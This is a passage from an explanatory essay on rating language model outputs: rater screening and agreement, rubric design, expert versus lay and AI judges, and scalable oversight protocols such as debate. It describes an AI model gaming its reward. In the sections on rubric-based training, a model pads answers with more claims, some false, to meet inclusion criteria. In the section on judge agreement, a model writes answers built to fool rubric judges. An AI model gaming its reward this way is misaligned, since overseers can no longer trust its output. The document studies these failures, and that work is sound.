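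Ouyang and colleagues also hired labellers from the same companies without screening them. The unscreened labellers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, and both groups preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. Screening evidently didn't make raters more consistent, unless the unscreened group had easier comparisons. But the team wanted raters who would notice harmful content, and raters who all overlook it can still agree closely with one another.

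Anthropic's team guessed that people who wrote well would also be good judges. It reviewed the roughly 20 crowd workers who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations with the chatbot were sophisticated and varied. The team later compared the workers' labels with its researchers' labels on about 320 examples and called the agreement poor. Good writing may therefore be a weak proxy for skill at judging, much as years in practice are for doctors, although the team had no weaker writers for comparison.

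DeepMind gave its raters 5 to 10 practice tasks with the correct answers explained, then used data only from those who correctly answered at least 75% of some further clear-cut examples. Such checks mainly select people who have understood the question.

Removing the work of less reliable raters may not help. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out workers who agreed less with the researchers did not improve the reward model. Training and firing may already have removed the worst raters, or the loss of data may have cancelled out the gain in quality.

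### Telling raters what "better" means

Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to consider whether a summary captured the essence of the post, was clear and accurate, served the same purpose as the post, was concise and matched the post's style. Qualities earlier in this list mattered more, but the team gave no firm rule for weighing them against each other and expected labellers to learn this from practice and feedback. Labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room and sometimes discussed disagreements with the researchers by video. The A level examiners in Elliott's study learned their standard in much the same way.

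The researchers treated their own judgement as the standard, but they often disagreed with one another. On the comparisons where labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. A hired labeller was thus about as close to a researcher's opinion as another researcher was. After discussing a comparison, the researchers agreed about 95% of the time. Much of their disagreement must have come from things that discussion could settle, such as an overlooked detail, unless they were giving way to one another, as Webber suspected one of the interns of doing.

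The InstructGPT team defined its terms at more length, but changed their order of importance. Raters put helpfulness first when labelling the training data. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers said was what they really cared about. If a user asks how to buy strong sleeping pills without a prescription, one answer might explain a method that works, while another refuses and suggests seeing a doctor. Raters should prefer the first answer under the training instructions and the second under the evaluation instructions. A rater who followed the wrong set would choose the wrong answer however well they understood the dangers of sleeping pills. Raters would make the same choice under either set on most ordinary requests, so using the wrong one would hardly lower average accuracy, but the errors would be concentrated in the dangerous cases.

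For the evaluations, labellers could still prefer an answer that was "much more helpful" and "only slightly less truthful / harmless" if the stakes were low, but they had to decide for themselves what counted as "much" and "slightly". All 19 labellers who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, yet labellers disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. Some of those comparisons must have been between answers of similar quality, but the survey is weak evidence that the labellers shared one standard.

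Ouyang and colleagues first asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", a loose question that made raters speculate about how somebody might use the output. They replaced it with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Most of these need little specialist knowledge, but one asked whether the output gave harmful advice, and a rater who doesn't know a painkiller's maximum dose can't reliably judge advice about how much to take.

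Anthropic mostly left "helpful" and "harmful" to the raters' intuition. Its researchers expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules, an idea close to Polanyi's argument about tacit knowledge. They also hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for less checking. But a crowd doesn't correct an oversight that most of its members share. The team had told workers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred answers containing broken web links. They had the expertise to check the links but no reason to do so, and the question "Do all the links work?" would have given them one.

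*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes an example of what a model trained on raters' choices may prefer. The researchers wrote two replies to a question about how American presidential elections work. In one, the assistant admitted it didn't know and suggested a web search. In the other, it explained the system fluently but gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. The reward models strongly preferred the second reply. They had learned only from text written by AI systems, so the unfamiliar style of human writing may have contributed to the error. But a rater who rewards a thorough and confident explanation without checking it would make the same choice.

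### Asking about one rule at a time

DeepMind divided good behaviour into 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." In one task, a rater saw a single rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it and reported whether it had. To test whether this was better than asking a general question, the team collected 1,078 conversations and had two raters independently judge each rule in each conversation. No rater judged more than five rules for the same conversation. One rule was a general ban on statements "that could be considered harmful".

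Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.37 on whether the chatbot had broken the general rule and 0.53 on whether it had broken any of the specific harm rules. Because the conversations were the same, this is some of the best evidence from AI labelling that precise questions make ordinary raters more consistent. But the two questions also cover different behaviour. A chatbot that claims to have feelings breaks one of the specific harm rules, although few people would call the claim harmful. If raters agreed on 80% of conversations under both questions, but found violations in 20% under the general rule and 40% under the specific ones, that difference alone would give alphas of about 0.38 and 0.58.

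Specific rules also leave gaps. People who tried to break the general rule found at least 19 of 566 conversations with harms that no specific rule covered. This is a reason to keep a general question even if raters answer it inconsistently. Raters can use it to find new faults, as OpenAI's testers might have done with GPT-4o, and the developer can then write a rule for each.

The DeepMind team used expertise mainly to write the rules. An in-house legal expert helped word those on legal, medical and financial advice. Under the medical rule, the chatbot should not offer medical advice and should suggest asking a doctor instead. A rater can see that the chatbot has recommended a dose without knowing whether the dose is safe. But the question is easier because raters judge whether the chatbot gave medical advice, not whether the advice was good, so excellent advice also breaks the rule.

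The team took a similar approach to factual accuracy. Raters saw an extract from a web page beside the chatbot's answer and judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the extract supported it. They could do this without knowing the subject, but a supported answer can still be wrong. When asked for the most performed Shakespeare play, Sparrow named *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and said it had been staged 118 times. The extract gave that figure, but the count covered only a sample of 1,000 productions. A theatre historian would have known that 118 was far too low.

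*Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowd workers agreed on which response was better overall 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, and they also agreed more with the researchers. Some of the disagreement about which response was better overall was evidently about how much weight to give safety. Separating the questions leaves that disagreement for the developer to settle, by deciding during training how to balance the two scores.

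### Why the agreement figures don't rank the designs

Of the four projects, Anthropic's had the loosest instructions and the lowest agreement figure. This does not show that looser wording produced worse raters, because two of the figures measure agreement with researchers and two measure agreement among raters, who may share a misreading.

Raw agreement also depends on the number of options. With equally likely options, chance agreement is 50% for two and 25% for four. Correcting for chance gives (0.63 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.26 for Anthropic's 63% and (0.46 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.28 for the 46% from 2019, so the 2019 labellers were about as far above chance as Anthropic's despite their lower raw figure. Similarly, Sparrow's 67% on the best of three answers corresponds to a reported alpha of 0.44, while InstructGPT's 73% would come to about 0.45 if raters had chosen between two equally likely options.

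The teams also handled close comparisons differently. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, and Anthropic dropped those where the worker had only the weakest preference, while the InstructGPT team encouraged raters to record ties.

Above all, some comparisons are much harder than others. In the summary project, the least proficient labellers agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time when choosing between two summaries by the same model, while the most proficient agreed with them about 85% of the time on the easiest pairs. That difference is larger than the gap between Anthropic's 63% and the summary project's 77%. The projects also used different models, and raters usually agree less when comparing two good answers than when comparing a good answer with a bad one. A fall in agreement over several years may therefore mean that the models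 have improved.

### Criteria written by doctors

More recent evaluations have increasingly used specialists. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote the criteria for scoring the replies. A criterion might be whether a reply tells someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. Such criteria are far more specific than asking whether a reply is good, and an AI system can apply them to thousands of replies.

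*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether replies met 34 criteria, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, on whether a model should have sought more context. Emergency referrals came second, at 25.8%, perhaps because physicians differ in how they weigh a missed emergency against a needless trip to hospital. Disagreement was lowest, at 19.2%, on how the model expressed uncertainty.

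The physicians judged that replies met the criteria 77% of the time. At that rate, they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so their actual agreement of 77.5% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36. Even with detailed criteria, the doctors were not close to unanimous. A detailed criterion can still contain a vague word, such as "appropriately", or require a judgement that doctors make differently. These figures don't show how much the physicians would have disagreed without the criteria, or whether laypeople would have done worse with them.

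*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, comes a little closer to comparing levels of expertise. A group of 90 physicians, mostly residents still in training, and a group of 45, mostly more senior attending physicians, judged whether replies by the same models met the same detailed criteria. Agreement was substantial but uneven. The groups would probably have agreed less if seniority greatly affected how doctors apply such criteria. But without an independent standard, we can't tell which group was right when they differed. The comparison is also limited because even residents know far more medicine than most people.

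OpenAI took almost the opposite approach in *GDPval* (2025), which tests AI models on the kind of work professionals are paid to do. Experts in the relevant occupation saw a request, its reference files and two or more pieces of work, without knowing whether a person or a model had produced each piece. They ranked the work and explained their choices in detail. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

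If the experts were choosing between two equally likely winners, 71% agreement is about 0.42 after correction for chance, slightly higher than the figure for HealthBench. This shows that experts can reach moderate agreement on a fairly loose question. The GDPval experts knew what a client in their field would want and had the original request, so they had less to guess than someone asked only whether an answer is "good". The result doesn't show that overall rankings beat detailed criteria, for the same reasons that the four earlier projects can't be ranked.

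### Experts and laypeople on the same outputs

None of these studies compares experts and laypeople on both precise and loose questions, as a test of the claim about expertise would require. The Sparrow and *Safe RLHF* studies used only laypeople. HealthBench and GDPval each used experts with only one type of question, and the outputs they evaluated were different. The translation experiment by Freitag and colleagues had three of the four groups needed, lacking only crowd workers who marked errors. Without that group, it is unclear how much of the crowd workers' poor performance was due to their looser scale. Many automatic metrics matched the professionals' error scores better than the crowd workers did.

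In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts and laypeople judged how well chatbots gave emotional support, using three qualities called Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. The study didn't vary the instructions.

| Agreement | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Between laypeople | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Difference | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

The experts agreed with one another much more than the laypeople did on every quality, but the gap was smallest on Endorse, where both groups agreed least. If Endorse is the vaguest of the three qualities, the weak form of the claim predicts this smaller gap in agreement. A gap of 0.32 does not support the strong form.

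There are several reasons not to rely on this pattern. Endorse may be hard to judge even if it is precisely defined. The experts' figures come from only 60 items, while the laypeople judged a larger set of 306. The 95% confidence interval for Endorse runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so the true lead could be close to zero or larger than the lead on Soothe. The experts' figures are weighted kappas and the laypeople's are intraclass correlations, although these two measures usually give similar results on the same data. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since experts from the same school of therapy could agree on a standard that does the users no good.

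Detailed instructions may also suit some qualities better than others. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of long answers to clinical questions, recommends fine-grained instructions for judging correctness and coarse ones for judging relevance. This recommendation is based on how closely an AI judge matched the experts, so it may not carry over to laypeople. It would make sense if correctness depends on individual statements, which a rater can check one by one, and relevance depends on the whole answer.

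### Turning one vague question into three

Suppose someone with advanced kidney disease writes to a chatbot: "My doctor told me to keep my potassium low. Can you suggest three cheap dinners I can cook in half an hour?" Answer A is cheerful and suggests a spinach and potato curry, a bean chilli, and a lentil soup, each ready in 25 minutes. Answer B is terse and suggests egg fried rice with cabbage, pasta with peppers, and a roast chicken that takes an hour and a quarter.

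When asked "Which answer is more helpful?", a rater who knows nothing about kidney disease will probably choose A, because it follows the instructions and sounds healthy. A dietitian will probably choose B, because spinach, potatoes, beans and lentils are all high in potassium, which can be dangerous for this person. The developer could instead ask three questions.

| Question | Answer A | Answer B | Who can judge |
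|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person cook all three dinners in half an hour? | Yes | No | Anyone who can read a recipe |
| Are all three dinners low enough in potassium for this person? | No | Yes | A dietitian |
| Which dinners would the person rather eat? | Preferred | Not preferred | The person who asked, or people like them |

A dietitian has no advantage on the first question and may do worse than an ordinary rater on the third, by guessing what patients ought to like. Only the second question may need an expert, depending on the procedure. If a dietitian sets a limit per meal and supplies a table of the potassium in foods, a layperson can add up the total. But boiling potatoes removes some of their potassium, so a layperson using figures for raw potatoes might reject a meal that a dietitian would allow.

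The example doesn't settle whether precise wording makes expertise more valuable. The dietitian probably gave the right answer to the vague question too, by realising that safety mattered most. Precise wording mainly shows the developer where the dietitian's time is worth paying for.

The three answers also don't determine which response should win. A wins if the developer puts following the request first, as the InstructGPT team roughly did during training, and B wins if the developer puts safety first. Under the vague question, each rater would have made that choice privately, and the developer might never have noticed that they were making it.

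Dividing the work this way can save a lot of expert time. If 200 of 1,000 requests involved a medical diet, the dietitian would answer one question about each of those 200, and other people could do the rest. But somebody has to pick out the 200. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), which used experts in dietetics and mental health, argues that an ordinary user may not recognise the importance of certain dietary restrictions. The request in this example mentions potassium, so a layperson could pass it on. If the person had written only that they had kidney disease and wanted cheap dinners, a layperson might have seen no reason to ask a dietitian.

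## AI judges and the problem of writing the rubric

Few experiments with human experts and novices fill all four cells of the two-by-two table, partly because such experiments are expensive. AI judges (language models that score or compare outputs) make them cheap. A researcher can replace a weak model with a strong one, add or remove a rubric (a written list of criteria), and rerun the same items within hours.

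### Planting faults in research reports

The closest thing to a full table comes from REFLECT, a benchmark described in *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). It tests whether AI judges can check the work of research agents, which are AI systems that search for sources, reason over many steps and write a report. Wang and colleagues had a language model plant one fault in a copy of each piece of work. For example, it changed "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound, in a passage about selenium in crops, and swapped two citation numbers in another passage. Two annotators checked that the altered copy contained the intended fault and the original did not. A judge then scored the two versions separately, and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score.

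Judges did better when they scored only the affected passage or reasoning step instead of the whole report or chain of reasoning. Here are the success rates under this "fine-grained" judging for a strong model, Gemini-3.1 Pro, and a much smaller one, Qwen3-8B.

| | Final reports, no rubric | Final reports, rubric | Reasoning steps, no rubric | Reasoning steps, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 56.9% | 55.7% | 55.4% |
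| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 34.0% | 25.7% | 20.0% |
| Stronger judge's advantage | −2.2 points | 22.9 points | 30.0 points | 35.4 points |

The results on final reports match the strong form of the claim. The stronger judge had no advantage without a rubric and a large one with it, so the rubric increased its advantage by about 25 points. On reasoning steps, however, the stronger judge already led by 30 points without a rubric, which contradicts the strong form. The rubric increased that lead by about 5 points, but only because the weaker judge did worse with it. That drop was 8 of 140 pairs and could easily be due to chance.

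The difference may arise because a reasoning step has an obvious purpose, to help answer the user's question, whereas a report can be good in many ways. If so, "How good is this step?" was already a fairly precise question.

The other two judges in the comparison make the result for final reports less dramatic. GPT-5.4 led Qwen3-8B by 9 points without a rubric and by 21 with one, so the interaction was about half as large. Qwen3-32B was the best of the four judges without a rubric, at 37.6%, but came third with one.

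### A better question or a finer scale

The rubric may have helped by making ties less likely, which doesn't depend on precise wording. Without a rubric, the judge gave one overall score from 1 to 10. With a rubric, it gave several scores from 1 to 5, and Wang and colleagues averaged them. A judge that slightly prefers the original passage might still give both versions 8 out of 10, and this tie counts as a failure. If it scored three qualities separately, the same judge might give the original 4, 4 and 4 and the altered version 4, 3 and 4. The averages are 4 and 3.67, so the judge succeeds without having learned anything new about what to look for.

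Ties also make the scores without a rubric hard to interpret. On final reports, both judges succeeded on about 25% of pairs. A judge that noticed no faults and scored at random, with ties half the time, would get that result, but so could one that usually tied and was nearly always right when it didn't. Wang and colleagues do not report how often judges tied. If Gemini-3.1 Pro had tied on 70% of pairs and Qwen3-8B on 50%, Gemini would have been right in 77% of the remaining cases and Qwen in 51%, which would make the stronger judge much better even without a rubric. Some ties are also reasonable. One planted fault changed "admits" to "admit", and two passages that differ by one letter deserve about the same mark.

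The reasoning steps provide a partial test of this explanation. Both prompts for judging them named the same three considerations: whether the step follows from earlier ones, how well the agent carries it out, and how much it contributes to the answer. The rubric differed only in making the judge score each consideration separately. If a finer scale were enough to raise success rates, it should have raised them here, but all four judges did worse, by between 0.3 points (Gemini-3.1 Pro) and 12.9 points (Qwen3-32B).

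This is evidence against the explanation, but judges may have tied less often on reasoning steps to begin with. Wang and colleagues also don't print their prompts for final reports, so it is unclear whether the rubric for those reports included qualities that the other prompt left out. Reporting the ties, or counting each one as half a success, would help settle the question.

### When the judge has to choose

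Another benchmark avoids ties by making the judge pick one of two answers. In *RubricBench* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already recorded a preference. They tested each judge with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with a human-written one. The human rubrics mostly consisted of four to six yes-or-no checks written for that particular request. These are the results for four of the seven judges:

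| Agreement with the human preference | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Human rubrics mostly brought the judges closer together. Gemini-3-Pro's lead over GPT-4o-mini fell from 17 points to 9, and six of the seven judges ended up between 82% and 86%. DeepSeek-v3.2 was an exception, going from slightly behind GPT-4o-mini to well ahead of it.

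The two benchmarks may support opposite conclusions because their rubrics leave different amounts of work to the judge. In REFLECT, the judge scores broad qualities and still has to find the fault. In RubricBench, somebody has already worked out what matters for each request, so the rubric comes close to a full procedure. We expect a detailed procedure to help weaker judges catch up, much as the leaflet helped the layperson check the painkiller's dose. This is only a guess, because the benchmarks also used different tasks and mostly different judges.

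Other evidence suggests that the kind of rubric matters for weak judges. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that smaller judges often need more explicit criteria to tell real from superficial compliance. However, in *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) gave three judges a set of 20 general criteria, and the smallest, Qwen3-32B, did worse with them than with no rubric.

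These results should not be applied directly to people. A weak model may struggle to read a long text or keep several scores apart, which Wang and colleagues suggest is why rubrics hurt weaker judges on reasoning steps. A human novice can usually do both and is more likely to lack knowledge of the subject. People can also ask what a question means, or work it out from who is asking, while a model with a short prompt usually can't. Each row in these tables is also a single model, so comparing two rows is more like comparing one doctor with one layperson than comparing doctors with laypeople as groups.

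### Who can write the criteria

The largest differences in the RubricBench table come from who wrote the rubric. Judges' own rubrics improved their accuracy by 2 to 19 points, and human rubrics added another 22 to 28. Generating more rubrics did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four rubrics of its own and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two human criteria.

One request in the benchmark reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The human rubric checks whether the answer points out that the rate is missing and asks for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a total over one that asks for the rate. Applying the human criteria takes little skill, but writing them required someone to notice that the question couldn't be answered without the rate.

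Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria in model-written and human-written rubrics. Depending on the method, the models' rubrics included 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the models' criteria matched no human criterion. Some of the unmatched criteria may still be good ones that the human writers missed. *RubricRAG* (2026) similarly finds that models capture the general intent of human rubrics but not their detailed clinical criteria.

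The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs. In many of them the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why some judges did worse than guessing. They also counted human preferences as correct, which favours human criteria. Trained annotators wrote better rubrics than these models did, but the study did not compare experts with laypeople as writers, so it does not show that writing a rubric takes expertise in the subject.

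A newer method did only slightly better. In *Rubricon* (2026), Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics for each task, pick the best, add missing criteria and remove misleading ones. They flagged a criterion as misleading if a weaker model's answers passed it more often than a stronger model's. The resulting rubrics agreed with human preferences on 59.8% of RubricBench pairs, counting only pairs with clearly different scores. On four other benchmarks, their rankings of answers correlated somewhat with those from expert rubrics (0.43 on average). Current models are stronger than GPT-5.1 and may write better rubrics, but Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the results.

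Experts can also contribute without writing the criteria themselves. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a method in which a model repeatedly revises a rubric wherever its scores differ from human scores. Even when the method started from a minimal draft, the resulting rubric matched hand-written ones, though people had to supply the scores. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, Hallmen and André (2026) had small models rate counselling conversations, either on general qualities such as empathy and clarity or on techniques from the experts' existing questionnaires. Using the questionnaires raised the correlation with experts' overall ratings from 0.32 to 0.42.

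### From judging to writing

A precise rubric therefore moves the need for expertise to an earlier stage. A cheap AI judge can check many answers against the painkiller's daily limit, but only after someone who knows the limit has written the question.

An oversight in writing the rubric affects every judgement made with it. Suppose the painkiller is dangerous for people with liver disease, and 50 of 1,000 chatbot answers recommend it to such people. A doctor who reads every answer and overlooks the problem one time in five will miss about 10 of them. AI judges using a rubric that covers only the dose will miss all 50, and adding more or better judges won't help as long as they keep to the rubric.

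Experts may also write criteria that don't match what they value in practice. Tkachenko and colleagues noticed that expert-written answers in HealthBench do not score highly on the benchmark's expert-written criteria. The experts may have written their answers hastily, but the criteria may also reward thoroughness more than experts normally would, as some clinical checklists appear to do.

### Nine ways for a rubric to fail

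*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine kinds of rubric failure, called the RubrIc-Failure Taxonomy (RIFT). The examples below are invented for a rubric on painkiller advice.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The advice is appropriate." |
| Ungrounded verification | "The dose matches the leaflet", when the judge has no leaflet |
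| Several requirements in one | "Gives the daily limit and warns about alcohol" |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about liver disease |
| Misalignment | "Explains who discovered the drug" |
| Rigidity | "Uses the words 'no more than 4 grams'", which rejects "at most eight 500 mg tablets" |
| Redundancy | Separate points for giving "the daily limit" and "the most you can take in 24 hours" |
| Hackability | "Mentions a doctor", which any passing mention satisfies |
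| Wrong weights | Five points for a friendly tone and one for a safe dose |

Only the first of these faults is vagueness in the ordinary sense. A rubric with any of the last five could be clear, and raters could agree completely when applying it.

To test whether these faults can be detected automatically, Aich and colleagues planted them in 60 rubrics written by human experts. They measured properties such as how many criteria a panel of simulated experts considered essential. A simple statistical model used the changes in these measurements to identify which of eight faults a rubric contained, and was right 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to name the fault directly, was right 56.7% of the time and judged only 18% of the undamaged rubrics to be sound. The comparison somewhat favoured the statistical model, because it used differences from the original rubric, which Claude never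 saw.

They also report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics were weighted backwards, giving more points to less essential criteria. But GPT-5.5, playing a panel of five experts, decided which criteria were essential, so the human experts may have been right in some cases. Random weights would have made about half of the rubrics backwards, so the experts' weights evidently tracked importance to some extent.

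### Agreement between judges and resistance to exploitation

Checking whether several judges reach the same scores with a rubric is not enough to test it, as Roy and colleagues show. They had one model write answers designed to score highly on a criterion while violating its intent. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 10. A third, which did not see the scores, judged whether each high-scoring answer was an exploit. The "fool rate" is the share of attempts that scored at least 7 and were judged to be exploits.

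Two existing methods for generating criteria, AgentEval and Inverse CAI, led to almost the same agreement between judges, with alphas of 0.58 and 0.56, but their fool rates were 33% and 52%. Another method, Auto-Rubric, had the lowest agreement of all, at 0.32, and the lowest fool rate, at 30%. That low fool rate may not be impressive, since its criteria applied to only about 3% of requests. The fool rates are also approximate, because a majority of a three-person human panel agreed with the third model's exploit labels only 73% of the time.

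Roy and colleagues think their own criteria were easier to exploit than some vaguer ones because specific wording gives an attacker a precise target. They kept the criteria specific and had a model rewrite them using examples of successful exploits. The model added, for instance, a clause about what not to reward or a limit on the score when something essential is missing. The fool rate fell from 46% to 36%, while agreement barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.52.

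### Criteria that change during grading

Even a careful expert may be unable to write all the criteria in advance. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine developers use a tool for building automatic checks of a language model's outputs. The model's task was to extract the names of people, organisations and other entities from 100 tweets. The developers chose criteria, marked a sample of outputs as good or bad, and saw how well the automatic checks matched their marks.

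The developers' criteria changed as they graded outputs, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". One developer said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Some wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two developers at first rejected any output that contained anything other than proper nouns, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike".

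Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. Their study of nine people doing one small task can't establish that in general, but A level examiners also seem to learn what a mark scheme means largely by marking scripts. Seeing outputs can change people's criteria in two ways that are hard to tell apart. The developer with the hashtags was probably working out a detail that had not come up before. The two who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised it was too strict, or may have lowered their standard to fit what the model could do.

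Seeing answers before writing a rubric helps the writer anticipate unexpected faults but can lower the standard. Zhang and colleagues kept the answers from their writers so that the criteria would depend only on the request. *OpenRubrics* (2025) instead has a model derive criteria by comparing preferred answers with rejected ones. This may catch more faults, but the criteria will also reflect any bad habits of the people who chose the preferred answers. Revising the criteria also makes earlier grades inconsistent with later ones. One developer twice marked an output as bad only to match previous grades.

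### Training a model against an incomplete rubric

An incomplete rubric does more damage in training than in evaluation, because training pushes the model towards whatever the rubric rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions. An AI judge decided which rubric criteria each answer met, and the model earned a higher reward for meeting more of them.

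They separated two problems. The first was that the judge could apply the rubric wrongly. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers to medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was crediting a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. So a judge's ability mattered a great deal even with fairly specific criteria.

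The second problem remained with the better judge. The three stronger models compared medical answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

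The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. A model can meet more of the inclusion criteria by writing more. Its answers did become longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list what a good answer should include than to list all the ways an answer could mislead. They did not test the explanation directly, for example by training on rubrics with more penalties.

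Without a rubric, the stronger models identified faults that the rubric led them to miss, which fits the view that skilled raters can supply a missing standard themselves. But no people judged these comparisons, so the models may simply penalize long answers more than patients or doctors would.

Researchers have proposed ways to limit such damage. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to exploit any one criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) is meant to repair the rubric before training starts. Leaving out criteria at random cannot add a missing one, and a repair can add it only if a person or model notices that it is missing.

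## What this implies for the design of scalable oversight

A good rubric has to come from someone who can tell good work from bad, and in scalable oversight there may be nobody who can. Researchers have proposed several ways for AI systems to help the overseer, usually called the judge. But each proposal ends with the judge answering a question, and some of these questions are much more precise than others.

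### What each protocol asks the judge

The best-known proposal is debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests that two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then decides which gave "the most true, useful information". The agents learn by playing this game against each other. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to refute, so an honest agent would win even when the judge could not have found the answer alone.

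The judge's question, taken literally, has two criteria, accuracy and usefulness. Suppose a patient asks whether to drink wine while taking a painkiller. One agent lists five true facts about how the drug works. The other warns that the combination can damage the liver, but misnames the enzyme involved. The first agent's information is more accurate, but the second's is more useful, and the judge has no instruction about which matters more.

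Another proposal is decomposition, in which a person or a model splits a hard question into easier ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes one version, iterated amplification, which combines the answers to the easier questions into a training signal for the hard one. A judge might only have to check how many grams of a painkiller an answer allows per day and whether it mentions liver disease, rather than decide whether the answer is safe. Each of these subquestions needs its own target, and somebody has to notice if an important one is missing.

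A third option is to have one AI system criticise another's work before the judge decides whether the work is correct. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, cite earlier findings that such critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invent problems. In their own experiments, "correct" is precise because a program either passes its tests or fails them. A critique of an essay might list six real faults, but the judge would still have to decide how good the essay needs to be.

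### Debate experiments use questions with known answers

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program checked that the quotations were real. Human judges chose the correct one of two answers 60% of the time with no help, 78% after "consultancy" (in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it), and 88% after a debate. But the team used only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous.

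In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on nine sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and scored them against the known answers. They left out the business ethics questions from one set because they lacked clearly correct answers. Those are the questions on which judges would be most likely to disagree about what they are meant to assess.

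The 2026 experiments follow the same approach. Elasky and colleagues used programming and logic problems. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used three collections of expert-level questions. Its models looked for the "crux" of a disagreement, the premise or step it depends on, and could change their positions instead of defending fixed ones. AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate.

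In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the group that read a debate and stayed at about 50% in the consultancy group. The debate group happened to start lower, so some of its improvement may be regression to the mean. These percentages imply about 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing.

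Researchers have good reason to choose such questions, because without a known answer, nobody can measure whether a debate led the judge to the right one (Irving and Askell, 2019, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*). But this means that all these experiments use precisely specified questions. Khan and colleagues found that the strongest of their AI judges was the most accurate whichever models were debating, and Kenton and colleagues found that judges' accuracy roughly followed their general ability. These results cover only the precise column of the two-by-two table, where nearly everyone expects skill to help.

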